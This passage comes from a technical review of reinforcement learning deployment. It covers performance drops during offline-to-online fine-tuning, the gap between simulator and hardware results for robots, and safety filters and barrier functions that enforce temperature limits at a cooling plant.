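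Keeping the recorded data does not always prevent a drop either. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) drew half of each training batch from the recorded data and started with 5,000 live examples from the offline policy, but the performance of existing methods still dropped on several tasks, including *kitchen-partial*. This result probably differs from Zhou and colleagues' because of the training algorithm. Zhou and colleagues kept using the offline method in their runs with recorded data, while de Lara and Shkurti switched to a standard online method without the offline method's pessimism. The switch itself may move a policy away from a good solution, even when the old data remain available.

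Their own explanation concerns the path between two good settings of a network's weights, the numbers its behaviour depends on. Fine-tuning moves the weights from one setting to the other. The team mixed the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions and measured the return of each mixture. On *kitchen-partial* and a door-opening task, all the existing methods had a stretch of poor policies between the two good ones. On a Hopper task, the return rose steadily from the old weights to the new for three of the four methods tested, and the same three fine-tuned without a drop.

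De Lara and Shkurti acknowledge that real training need not follow a straight line. Poor policies along the line also describe the problem more than they explain it, because they don't show why the offline method ended up on the wrong side of the gap. For an operator who hopes to solve the problem with more logs, a separate test is more informative. The team recorded increasingly large datasets from a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the data were sufficient to learn an optimal policy offline, fine-tuning quickly made that policy worse.

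### How far performance falls, and for how long

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures both in unusual detail. Its method, HiP3, trains a pool of policies with different degrees of caution, chooses among them at each step, and continues training the one it chooses. The tests used two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Some policies learned from data recorded by a random policy, and others from mixed data recorded while an earlier policy was still training.

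The researchers fine-tuned each policy on the original task and on an altered one with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. They ran each of the eight combinations three times. The drop in the table is relative to performance before fine-tuning. The lowest score is on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The last column shows how long the median recovery would take at a plant that makes 288 decisions a day.

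| Task and recorded data | Relative drop | Lowest score | Median steps to recover (range) | Days at a plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random | 1.2 | 33.2 | 8,000 (7,000–9,000) | 28 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 1.4 | 46.6 | 11,000 (7,000–18,000) | 38 |
| Hopper, random | 12.1 | 14.5 | 24,000 (15,000–31,000) | 83 |
| Hopper, mixed | 16.7 | 43.0 | 18,000 (12,000–28,000) | 63 |
| Altered HalfCheetah, random | 8.3 | 27.0 | 7,000 (6,000–10,000) | 24 |
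| Altered HalfCheetah, mixed | 7.6 | 39.3 | 9,000 (7,000–12,000) | 31 |
| Altered Hopper, random | 14.6 | 11.2 | 26,000 (13,000–38,000) | 90 |
| Altered Hopper, mixed | 20.4 | 27.7 | 17,000 (10,000–24,000) | 59 |

The median recovery took 12,000 steps. Eighteen of the 24 runs recovered within 20,000 steps, and all 24 recovered within 38,000. The walking robot described earlier makes 20 decisions a second, so 12,000 steps take it ten minutes and 38,000 take about half an hour. At a plant where the policy makes 288 decisions a day, the same numbers of steps take 42 days and 132 days.

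The choice of robot affected the results more than the changes to the task did. Hopper's performance dropped further than HalfCheetah's and took longer to recover, possibly because a fall ends Hopper's run, while HalfCheetah can continue after a stumble. Altering the task made the drops deeper, especially for HalfCheetah, but changed the median recovery times by no more than 2,000 steps.

On the original tasks, the calibrated method of Nakamoto and colleagues had an average drop of 3.4, compared with 7.9 for HiP3. On the altered tasks, its average drop was 13.4, close to HiP3's 12.7. The advantage may have disappeared because calibration relies on the returns in the old data, which no longer describe a task with new physics and rewards. The same problem could arise at a plant that has replaced a chiller or changed its electricity tariff since recording its logs.

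These recovery times may be optimistic. A run counted as recovered at the first checkpoint where its score was back to the starting level, so one lucky measurement could end the count early. HiP3 also trains partly on experience from a learned simulator, which reduces the number of real steps it needs. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), the performance of a Hopper policy fine-tuned with implicit Q-learning dropped sharply, later recovered, and finished above its offline level after a million steps, which would take a plant nine and a half years.

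A real plant could take more or fewer than 12,000 decisions to recover, so these figures can't be used to predict its recovery time. Recovery could be slower because a plant has to wait for each season, whereas simulated robots restart immediately after a failure and can revisit the same situations thousands of times. But it could also be faster, because a plant has five minutes of computing time between decisions, enough for many more updates on each new reading, and its policy may need to look only a short way ahead.

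A little evidence comes from physical robots. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a policy for a robot arm that inserts a plastic block with pegs into matching holes. Success rose from 13 of 20 attempts to all 20 after 18 minutes and about 8,000 decisions, including the warm-up. A plant would take 28 days to make that many decisions. The before-and-after comparison does not show whether performance dipped during fine-tuning.

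### Why results differ between tasks

Some methods fine-tune well on one task and fail on another. On a large simulated maze, a method that starts from the pretrained policy and discards the recorded data far outperforms one that discards the policy and keeps the data. On a task in which a robot hand relocates an object, the second method does better.

*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al.) explains this by comparing the frozen policy's return with the average return in the recorded data. If the policy does clearly better (the *superior* regime), fine-tuning should stay close to the policy. If it does clearly worse (the *inferior* regime), fine-tuning should keep using the data. If the two are *comparable*, the choice between these approaches should matter little.

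They tested these predictions in 63 settings (21 task-dataset pairs, each with three offline methods). The predictions were correct in 45 settings and the opposite of the result in three.

| Regime | Settings | Policy-based methods better | No clear difference | Data-based methods better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | 32 | 24 | 6 | 2 |
| Comparable | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Inferior | 23 | 1 | 3 | 19 |

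Predictions were least accurate in the comparable regime, where two of eight were correct, although most of the differences there were small. For each setting, the team compared the better of two policy-based methods with the better of two data-based ones, so the predictions are likely to be less reliable for an operator who has to choose a single method in advance.

The regimes also help explain when the value function breaks down. In a representative pair of runs without recorded data, the error on the old data peaked near 100 in the superior regime, and the Q-values remained stable. In the inferior regime, the error exceeded 1,000 within the first 100,000 steps, and the Q-values diverged. The downward spiral may therefore be a serious danger mainly for policies that were already worse than their data.

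A policy that performs badly at the start also has less room to get worse. In Cho and colleagues' door-opening task, removing recorded data caused only a small drop because the policy rarely succeeded to begin with. In their other tests, keeping the policy close to its starting point helped most when that starting point was good.

To separate the losses from the gains, Li and colleagues break down the best return reached during fine-tuning:

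best return = starting level + (lowest return − starting level) + (best return − lowest return)

The starting level is the same reference point they use to measure the drop. In the earlier example, it was the logs' average of 75, and the lowest point was 50. If the policy later reaches 90, the equation reads

90 = 75 − 25 + 40

The team calls the loss of 25 a lack of *stability* and the gain of 40 *plasticity*. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot explain the drop by itself. It also overstates some gains. Of the 40 points, 25 only restore performance already available from the logs, and a policy that fell further before reaching 90 would have a higher plasticity score.

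In a plant, an inferior policy is roughly one that does worse than the existing controller, and Qin and colleagues' results with offline selection suggest this could realistically happen. The operator needs the frozen policy's live return to find out which regime applies, so even a short trial of the frozen policy before fine-tuning could help in choosing a method, provided the weather during the trial is similar to that in the logs.

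### Networks that stop adapting

A policy can avoid a performance drop and still fail to improve. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to improve to changes inside the network during long offline training. The paper uses "plasticity" to mean a network's ability to learn from new data, not an increase in return.

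The team's networks consist of units that pass on a signal when their input is positive and output zero otherwise. A unit that outputs zero in a state learns nothing from it. They therefore measured the share of units that were active in each of a set of states and averaged the results. A low average suggests that much of the network has stopped responding to new experience.

Researchers trained maze-running policies offline for 250,000, 500,000, one million and two million updates, repeating the experiment 20 times. All four versions performed about equally well before fine-tuning, but the share of active units fell as offline training went on. The versions trained longest then gained the least from live experience, and those with one or two million updates barely improved. Offline performance alone would have given an engineer no reason to stop training early.

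Longer training changes other things too, so the correlation does not prove that inactive units caused the plateau, but an intervention adds some support. Before fine-tuning, the team trained a new network to copy the old policy's actions, while leaving a random half of its units untouched. This raised the total score after fine-tuning on six tasks from 362 to 472. Replacing the policy with an untrained network also raised the score, to 402, so the old weights were apparently hurting performance on some of these tasks. Li and colleagues found something similar in the inferior regime, where resetting the networks but keeping the recorded data worked better than keeping the trained networks in 13 of 23 settings.

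The copying procedure is consistent with Cho and colleagues' advice to stay close to the pretrained policy. Both preserve the policy's *behaviour*, although copying replaces the weights that produce it. Resetting the policy without copying it leaves a new network with almost no skill, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a building full of people.

The disagreement about the value function is harder to settle. When Huang and colleagues copied the value function into a new network along with the policy, performance dropped sharply at the start of fine-tuning. Copying only the policy largely avoided this. Even small errors in copying the old values may have misled the policy. But Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, never train a value function during the main offline phase. They clone the recorded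 behaviour, then briefly train a new value function on the same data before fine-tuning. Their method matched or beat the usual approach on most of their tasks. On a difficult block-moving task, an inherited value function kept giving low estimates, while the new one's estimates rose quickly.

Whether it is better to keep the inherited value function or train a new one may depend on how many situations the logs cover. Zhou and colleagues found that an inherited value function sped up fine-tuning in mazes, where the data covered many situations, but brought little benefit in some other tasks. This weakens the case for relying on an inherited value function in a plant whose logs cover few situations. However, none of these studies tested this on a plant, and a new value function would still have to learn from the same logs.

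The timing also differs. The drops in the HiP3 experiments ended within 38,000 steps, whereas Huang and colleagues compared methods after 300,000, which is almost three years at 288 decisions a day. The early drop is therefore the more urgent problem in a plant's first weeks, and a network that has stopped adapting may go unnoticed for much longer.

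## What changes between simulator and hardware

A policy trained in a simulator can try far more actions than a plant's logs contain, so it suffers less from narrow data. But some of the simulated consequences are wrong. For example, a cup that stays in the gripper in simulation may slip out on a real robot.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's results in the two. The performance gap is the one that matters to an operator, and it can be small even when the reality gap is large. For example, simulating the wrong floor colour makes no difference to a robot that walks without a camera. But a slight error in simulated fingertip friction can make a real robot hand drop whatever it holds.

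### What the policy does wrong

Contact is hard to simulate because real surfaces deform, stick and slip. To save computing time, simulators usually treat objects as rigid and contacts as points, and the robot's grip then fails in ways it never did in training. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018), OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to a series of requested orientations. On the real hand, the edge of an object sometimes caught in a screw hole that did not exist in the simulator. Errors in simulated mass also cause failures. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) had a low-cost robot arm put household objects into a plastic bin. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm often knocked it out of place.

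Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the requested torque at once and in full. Real motors lag, their gears have some play, and a draining battery lowers the maximum torque. As a result, the robot moves late or jerkily, especially at speed. *AGILE* (2026), which describes a training workflow for humanoid robots, reports that some policies commanded motions too aggressive for real motors to follow during the workflow's development.

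Delay has a similar effect, but it can come from anywhere between the camera and the motor. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a racing drone with a reaction delay of 40 milliseconds. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 1.1 metres in that time, so a policy trained without the delay would steer based on a position the drone had already left.

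Sensor errors do the most damage when they persist. Many simulators add fresh random noise to each reading, which a policy can average out. But at racing speed, motion blur makes a drone's estimate of its own position drift. If the estimate is half a metre too far left, the drone will fly half a metre off course until something corrects the estimate. Andrychowicz and colleagues avoided some of these errors by not using their robot hand's touch sensors, whose readings also depended on air pressure and temperature.

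Real camera images also look different from simulated ones. For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network on simulated images to estimate a cube's position and orientation. Without varied lighting, colours and camera angles in training, its average orientation error was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, no better than random guessing (about 127°). With this variation, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

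Wear and repairs change a robot after engineers have fitted the simulator to it. Its performance may drift, or it may start to vibrate. OpenAI's robot hand shows roughly how large the effect could be, although the team had changed the equipment deliberately. In 2018, a policy achieved a median of 13 successful rotations in a row. When the team ran the same frozen policy on the altered hand in 2019, the median was 2.

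Training also reinforces movements that score well only because the simulated physics is wrong. Training on recorded data can similarly favour an action whose value is overestimated, but in a simulator the policy also practises the mistake. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports an example with neural networks that predict the next state of a four-legged robot. The researchers trained policies inside these networks, then tested them in a conventional physics model. The policy from the original network had an expected return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of test episodes. Policies from three rebuilt networks had expected returns of 3.79 to 5.13 and fell in every episode.

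That test used no hardware, so the rate of real falls is unknown. It also showed that counting falls is not enough, because policies trained in the two most damaged versions of the simulator stood still, ignored all commands and so never fell.

Errors in scoring can also mislead training. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture.

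### Correcting the simulator with measurements

To find out how wrong a simulator is, engineers can record the commands sent to the real robot, replay them in simulation and compare the movements. Aljalbout and colleagues define the replay error as

E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖s_t^sim − s_t^real‖²

where s_t is the robot's state at step t and T is the number of steps. *System identification* means adjusting the simulator's settings until this kind of error is small.

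*Towards bridging the gap* (2025) describes a procedure for fitting a simulator to a legged robot. Engineers fix the robot's body in place with its legs in the air, move the joints, and record the commands and the resulting positions. They then run the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies, each with different guesses for the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of every joint, plus one delay for the whole robot. An evolutionary search generates new guesses near the settings that best reproduced the recorded positions, then repeats the test. For a robot with 12 joints, the search covers 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 settings.

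Data recorded with a robot's legs off the ground contain no information about how its feet grip the ground. Walking data would help, but the robot has to walk well enough to produce them. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports that the initial policy for Digit, a humanoid robot, failed outright at walking backwards. The recordings therefore contained no valid backward steps. The researchers also found no simulator settings that reproduced the falls, so their method was least able to help with the movement that had gone worst in the first trials.

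Some errors remain whatever the settings, for instance when a simulator treats a flexible part as rigid. A *learned residual model* keeps the simulator and adds a correction learned from real data. In *ASAP* (2025), the correction changes the action:

s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δa_t)

Here f_sim is the simulator, a_t is an action recorded on the robot, and Δa_t is the correction. Researchers train a second network to choose Δa_t so that the simulated movement matches the recorded one. If a real knee motor is weaker than the simulated motor, the network can learn to reduce the simulated command.

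Kaufmann and colleagues corrected how their simulator modeled both the drone's movement and its sensing. They first trained a policy for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes. That policy flew the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras supplied its exact position. The team used these flights to model the errors in the simulated accelerations and in the drone's own position estimates. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

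The resulting drone won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Four of its ten losses followed a collision with the opponent, and four followed a collision with a gate. A second round of corrections brought almost no improvement. Fifty seconds of data helped a lot because the drone would fly the same track again. The team warns that the system can fail if the surroundings look different.

A correction based on one movement can carry over to others. *Contact-UAN* (2026) used 6.5 minutes of recordings of a humanoid walking to correct its simulated motors. Policies trained in the corrected simulator used 20% less torque when running and had a 43% smaller error when applying a requested force.

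Engineers can also fine-tune the policy on the robot itself. Zhou and colleagues did this with their block-inserting arm, although its first policy came from recorded data instead of a simulator. Rewards can be hard to compute on hardware, because simulated rewards often depend on information that a real robot cannot measure, such as the exact collisions between objects. Performance may also still drop at first.

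### Training in many simulators at once

Instead of finding the right settings, engineers can train the policy to cope with many wrong ones. This is *domain randomisation*. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws new values for settings such as mass, friction and delay. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) gives the objective as an average over environments. With the settings written as ξ, it is

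max over θ of E_{ξ∼ρ} E_{τ∼(π_θ, ξ)} [ Σₜ γᵗ r_t ]

where θ stands for the policy's weights, ρ for the distribution of settings, and τ for a run with one set of them. The policy does not have to be best in any single simulator. It has to have the highest average.

Training on a wide range of simulated conditions can make a policy cautious. Suppose a fast gait earns a reward of 10 on a floor with good grip and −10 on a slippery floor, where the robot falls, while a slow gait earns 6 on both. If 90% of the simulated floors have good grip, the fast gait averages 8, so training favours it. If only half do, the fast gait averages 0, so training favours the slow one. The robot will then walk slowly on a real floor with good grip and earn 6 instead of 10.

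A policy with memory can avoid part of this loss by inferring the conditions it is in. After OpenAI's 2018 policy had handled the simulated block for five seconds, its memory indicated with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, the policy completed a median of 13 rotations, compared with 3.5 for a policy without memory.

Such a policy is most vulnerable before it has gathered this information. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* reports 10,000 simulated trials in which later turns of the whole cube took about four seconds each and the first took about 1.6 seconds longer. Failures were also much more common early in a trial. A frozen policy can therefore perform badly at first and then improve, though here the improvement took seconds rather than weeks.

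Andrychowicz and colleagues also measured how much randomisation contributed. They varied masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%, along with delays, noise and other settings. They then trained policies without some or all of these variations and gave each policy ten trials on the real hand. The median was 13 rotations with all the variations, 2 without variations in the physics and 0 without any. The fully randomised policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the same performance in simulation that the policy trained without variations reached in three years.

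Choosing the ranges by hand is difficult, so OpenAI automated it in 2019. Training began in one simulator fitted to the real hand. The program repeatedly set one parameter to the edge of its range and tested the policy there. It widened the range if the policy did well and narrowed it if the policy did badly. After about two weeks of training, the policy with automatic ranges managed a median of 11.5 rotations on the real hand, while the one with hand-chosen ranges managed 1. A policy trained for longer, with wider ranges and more computing power, reached 42.

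Wider ranges do not always help. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found that a narrow range often improved transfer, but widening it further could undo some of the gain. OpenAI's result is compatible with this, because its program widened a range only when the policy performed well enough, and the policy had memory and months of training. Policies trained for less time and on fixed ranges have fewer ways to avoid becoming too cautious.

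Randomisation also cannot prepare a policy for something the simulator lacks. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested a humanoid on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick. The researchers trained the domain-randomised policy several times from different random starting points, and the robot fell with every version. It crossed the mat with every version trained by their own method, which disturbs the joint torques during training. Disturbed torques may resemble the effects of soft ground more closely than changes in mass or friction do.

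*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. This seems the better default when engineers can measure the machine before launch. Broad randomisation makes more sense when the properties will change, as when a robot has to handle unfamiliar objects.

### The same policy in both places

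The most direct evidence comes from running the same unchanged policy in simulation and on hardware. Hickok did this with five policies on a robot arm, using the same 45 object arrangements in both. Four were neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote control code and used one of those networks, Galaxea 0.5, for grasping.

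*RESET* (2026) tested control programs on four kinds of robot without editing the code or intervening during trials. The programs are not neural policies, but the results show how much the gap between simulator and hardware can vary from one robot to another.

| Test | Success in simulation | Success on hardware | Hardware trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hickok: GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 45 |
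| Hickok: Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 45 |
| Hickok: GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 45 |
| Hickok: π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 45 |
| Hickok: MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 45 |
| *RESET*: Dual-arm Franka | 96% | 95% | 80 |
| *RESET*: xTrainer | 97% | 91% | 80 |
| *RESET*: ARX LIFT2 | 80% | 76% | 80 |
| *RESET*: Unitree G1 humanoid | 84% | 33% | 40 |

In 57 of Hickok's 225 pairs of trials, the policy succeeded in simulation and failed on the robot, while in 10 it did the reverse. That difference is too large to be due to chance. In the *RESET* tests, the robots with fixed bases lost at most six percentage points, but the humanoid lost 51. A simulator's accuracy for one robot is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy for another.

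Policies with perfect scores in simulation can still differ on hardware. *Hiking in the Wild* (2026) compared two versions of a humanoid's stair-climbing policy, both of which succeeded in every simulated trial. On the real robot, one succeeded in 10 of 10 trials and the other in 8 of 10. The better one also placed its feet more fully on the steps, and the robot could slip and fall after stepping on an edge. With ten trials each, a difference of two could be luck, but foot placement indicated a risk of falling that the success rate could not show.

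Policies trained on real recordings often do worse in simulation than on hardware. In *GSWorld* (2025), two such policies averaged 50% and 55% on a real robot arm, but 41% and 43.5% in simulation. The gap was larger in *SimFoundry* (2026), where one policy succeeded at stacking dishes in 100% of real trials and 34% of simulated ones. Policies seem to lose performance when they leave the environment they trained in, whether they move from simulation to hardware or the reverse. An operator therefore cannot lower simulated scores by a standard amount to estimate hardware performance without knowing where the policy was trained.

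### Choosing between policies in simulation

A simulator that predicts the wrong success rates may still rank policies correctly. If it overstated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, its ranking would still match the one on hardware.

Hickok's simulator ranked all five policies correctly, which a random ordering would have a 1 in 120 chance of doing. But it overstated their success rates by between 9 and 31 percentage points, so the sizes of the differences between policies did not carry over to the real arm. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded in 22 trials and MolmoAct2 in 11. On the real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 8 and MolmoAct2 in 7.

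Other tests gave similar results. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), simulation identified the better of two policies in eight of nine comparisons, although its success rates were off by 31 points on average. *DREAM* (2026) reports that simulation ranked three policies correctly on both of its tasks, though it usually underestimated success by 7 to 14 points. These rankings are far better than those from fitted Q evaluation on the *NeoRL* walking tasks, which were near random, but the policies and tasks were different.

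Simulators rank policies less reliably outside the conditions engineers tuned them for. SIMPLER is a widely used simulator for comparing robot-arm policies. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) used it to rank five policies and found a rank correlation of 0.60 with published real results, which corresponds to ordering eight of the ten pairs correctly. Hickok cites a separate test with 1,115 real trials, in which SIMPLER's ranking agreed only weakly with the real one.

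Soft objects are another weak point for simulators. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports that results from a standard simulator had a correlation of only 0.24 with real results for threading a rope, compared with 0.65 for pushing a rigid block. The researchers' own simulator, built from scans of the real scene, did better. Both in that simulator and on the robot, one policy's success at packing a soft toy peaked after 5,000 training iterations and fell sharply by 7,000, so an engineer could have used the simulator to choose when to stop training.

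A high correlation between simulated and real results may not mean that the simulator ranks policies correctly. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual measure, Pearson's r, shows how closely results follow a straight line and can be unstable when policies perform similarly. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for one policy across general manipulation tasks, which shows that results in the simulator reflected which tasks were harder, but not that they could be used to choose between policies. Adding three precision tasks lowered the correlation to 0.74. On one task, the policy succeeded in 70% of real trials and never in simulation.

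The simulator used for the comparison can also favour one of the candidates. OpenAI tested its 2019 robot-hand policies in simulators with the manually chosen ranges. The policy trained on those same ranges averaged 42.5 rotations, slightly more than the 40.5 for a policy trained equally long with automatic ranges. On the real hand, the first policy averaged 2.7 rotations and the second 13.3. Testing candidates in a simulator that none of them trained in would reduce the advantage of familiar test conditions.

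*MANIGUARD* (2026) tested three policies on a real arm and in simulation, with 30 attempts in each of 12 matched conditions. Simulated and real results for completing the task safely had a correlation of 0.88, but the paper concluded that simulation could show only which policy was safer, not how unsafe it was. An operator can use such a result to decide which policy to try first, but calculating the excess harm over the incumbent requires a violation rate measured on hardware.

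### The missing first trials

Papers on robot learning rarely separate the first hardware trials from those run after repairs and adjustments. The *AGILE* paper names the main problems that arose during development but does not count failures, and it presents the final transfer to hardware through demonstrations instead of success rates. Kaufmann and colleagues pooled 483 of Swift's laps, recorded over a week on the track, so the published lap times do not show how the first day compared with the last.

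Andrychowicz and colleagues are unusually open about hardware damage. The robot hand broke so often that repairs became one of the main difficulties of the project, and repairs often changed how the hand behaved. The vertical wrist joint failed most often. Locking it raised the median number of rotations from 13 to 28.5, probably because the policy most often dropped the block while tilting the wrist down. The paper lists the result of every trial, from 50 rotations down to 1. It sorts them by size, so a reader can see how uneven the policy's performance was but can't tell whether the bad trials came first.

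The *RESET* results for the ARX LIFT2 are closer to what an operator needs, because the researchers had not used this robot to build or check their simulator and they froze the programs before the trials. The robot succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts, and repeating each attempt in simulation with the same layout gave the same outcome 90% of the time. But the test covered only eight tabletop tasks, and people placed the objects by hand before each trial.

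## Early constraint violations and the filters that block them

A policy can earn a better return than the old controller and still break limits more often, because the return may not count violations. At the cooling plant Luo and colleagues studied, the reward was the negative of energy use, and warmer supply water generally takes less energy to produce. A policy that lets the water rise above its 45°F limit can therefore earn a higher reward than one that keeps it within the limit.

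Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each violation, but someone has to decide how much energy a violation is worth. Luo and colleagues found such figures very hard to obtain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020) warns that with fixed penalties a policy may learn only to save energy or only to avoid violations.

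### A limit on the average

The usual alternative keeps rewards and violations apart. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward r, and training looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d

where E is the average over many runs and d is the cost budget. In the simplest case, c is 1 when a step breaks a limit and 0 otherwise.

A budget for the average still permits individual violations, including long ones. Suppose each run at the cooling plant lasts one day, the budget is 0.3 violations per day, and there is no discounting. One policy lets the water get too warm for a single five-minute step on three days in ten. Another has no violations on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day the water is too warm for 30 steps, or two and a half hours. Both average 0.3 and satisfy the constraint. If the bad days fall at random, a 30-day trial of the second policy has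 a 74% chance of missing them all. A budget of 0 would rule out both policies, but unpredictable weather might mean that no policy meets it.

Many algorithms handle the constraint by putting a price λ on violations and adjusting it during training. With R(π) for the policy's expected return and C(π) for its expected cost, they solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of R(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

and after each update they add a small multiple of C(π) − d to λ. If the budget is 20, the measured cost is 60 and the multiple is 0.01, λ rises by 0.4. When λ starts at zero, the policy has to exceed its budget before violations cost it anything. Le and colleagues report that a learned price gave larger energy savings and fewer temperature and humidity violations than fixed penalties, in tests based on recorded data from an experimental server room.

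The penalty weight on safety violations (λ) learned in offline training may be useless once the policy goes live. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated task called BallCircle, where one offline method ended with a λ of about 1,500 but online fine-tuning needed about 0.65. Too high a λ keeps the policy from trying anything new. Restarting λ from zero caused many violations and slowed learning.

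### Limits on actions and limits on measurements

The plant's program can enforce limits on actions exactly, but not limits on sensor readings. The two kinds have these forms:

x ≤ aₜ ≤ y

c_s(sₜ, …, s_{T_c}) ≤ u

Here aₜ is the action, and the program has to predict c_s, a summary of later readings such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes.

An exact limit on a setting does not guarantee that the measurement people care about stays within that limit. At the plant, the thermometer inside a chiller could read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, so a 47°F setting produced water that the main sensor measured at 45°F. If the chiller's thermometer had read 2°F lower instead, a permitted setting of 45°F would have produced 47°F water.

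The limits are also hard to write down. Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some of the limits they listed conflicted, and at times no action was permitted.

### How the plant's filter works

Luo and colleagues enforced the sensor limits with a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks or alters those it predicts to be unsafe. For each candidate action that satisfies the action limits, ten neural networks predict the energy use and the highest or lowest reading of each limited sensor over the next 15 minutes. The networks have the same design but start from different random weights and receive the training data in different orders, so their predictions vary.

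The program calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten predictions. It keeps an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

for every upper limit u, with a matching rule for lower limits. The team set α to 1. From the remaining actions, the program usually picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use plus α times its spread. When it explores, it subtracts the spread instead, which favours uncertain actions that might save energy. Even then it chooses only from actions that passed the filter.

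The following case has invented numbers and a limit of 45°F.

| Action | Predicted peak | Spread | Peak plus spread | Predicted power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44.2°F | 0.5°F | 44.7°F | 290 kW | Passes |
| B | 44.6°F | 0.9°F | 45.5°F | 270 kW | Blocked |
| C | 43.5°F | 0.3°F | 43.8°F | 320 kW | Passes |

If the power predictions are equally uncertain, the program picks A. It blocks B, which would use less power, even though B's mean prediction is within the limit. With α = 2, A's figure would be 45.2°F, so only C would be allowed, which uses 10% more power.

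If the spread correctly described a normally distributed error, action A would break the limit about 5% of the time, and an action exactly at the α = 1 threshold would break it 16% of the time. The true risk is probably higher, because the spread measures only how much the networks disagree, not events that none of them could predict, such as a crowd arriving in the building.

### When all ten networks make the same mistake

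Now suppose the old controller always set the chillers to 42°F, and the water peaked at about 44°F. Action D raises the setting to 47°F. The logs contain no data on that setting, and the networks may have learned to predict the water temperature without using the setting. In that case, all ten predict about 44.0°F, with a spread of 0.1°F. The total of 44.1°F passes easily, although the real water could reach 48°F. If the power predictions do take the setting into account, D may also appear to use the least power, and the program will choose it.

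Luo and colleagues encountered this kind of error when their networks, which often made no use of the actions, still predicted the old controller's data well because many actions in those data never changed. Training ten networks instead of one does not help, since all ten lack the same evidence about what happens when those actions change.

Searching through many actions makes such errors more dangerous. If 50,000 of the 100,000 candidates are unsafe and the filter misses one in a thousand of those, 50 unsafe actions get through. When breaking the limit saves energy, one of those 50 is likely to rank first.

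To detect the problem, the engineers changed one setting at a time in recorded situations and compared the predicted effect with what they expected from historical data and their knowledge of the equipment. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships, and the average result became the main criterion for deploying a new model. They also chose the networks' inputs by hand and trained only on data gathered by the new policy, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. Training only on the new policy's data is of little use on the first day, when the policy has gathered almost none.

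In the live trial, the policy kept within the sensor limits about as often as the old controller, but this is an average over the whole experiment, so the policy could have broken the limits more often in the first few weeks.

The filter also checks only the next 15 minutes. Switching off a chiller might pass that check but leave too little cooling an hour later, when the two-hour rule still prevents a restart. The team therefore left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules.

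### Barrier functions, fixed rules and convex correction

A *control barrier function* reduces the danger of looking only a short way ahead by restricting how quickly a system may approach a limit. The function h(s) is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In a simple version, an action is acceptable only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) h(current state)

where κ is between 0 and 1. With h equal to 45 minus the water temperature and κ = 0.2, water at 44°F may warm to at most 44.2°F in the next step, and water at 44.9°F to at most 44.92°F. The temperature can get close to 45°F but cannot pass it. If the policy proposes an unacceptable action, an optimiser replaces it with the nearest acceptable one.

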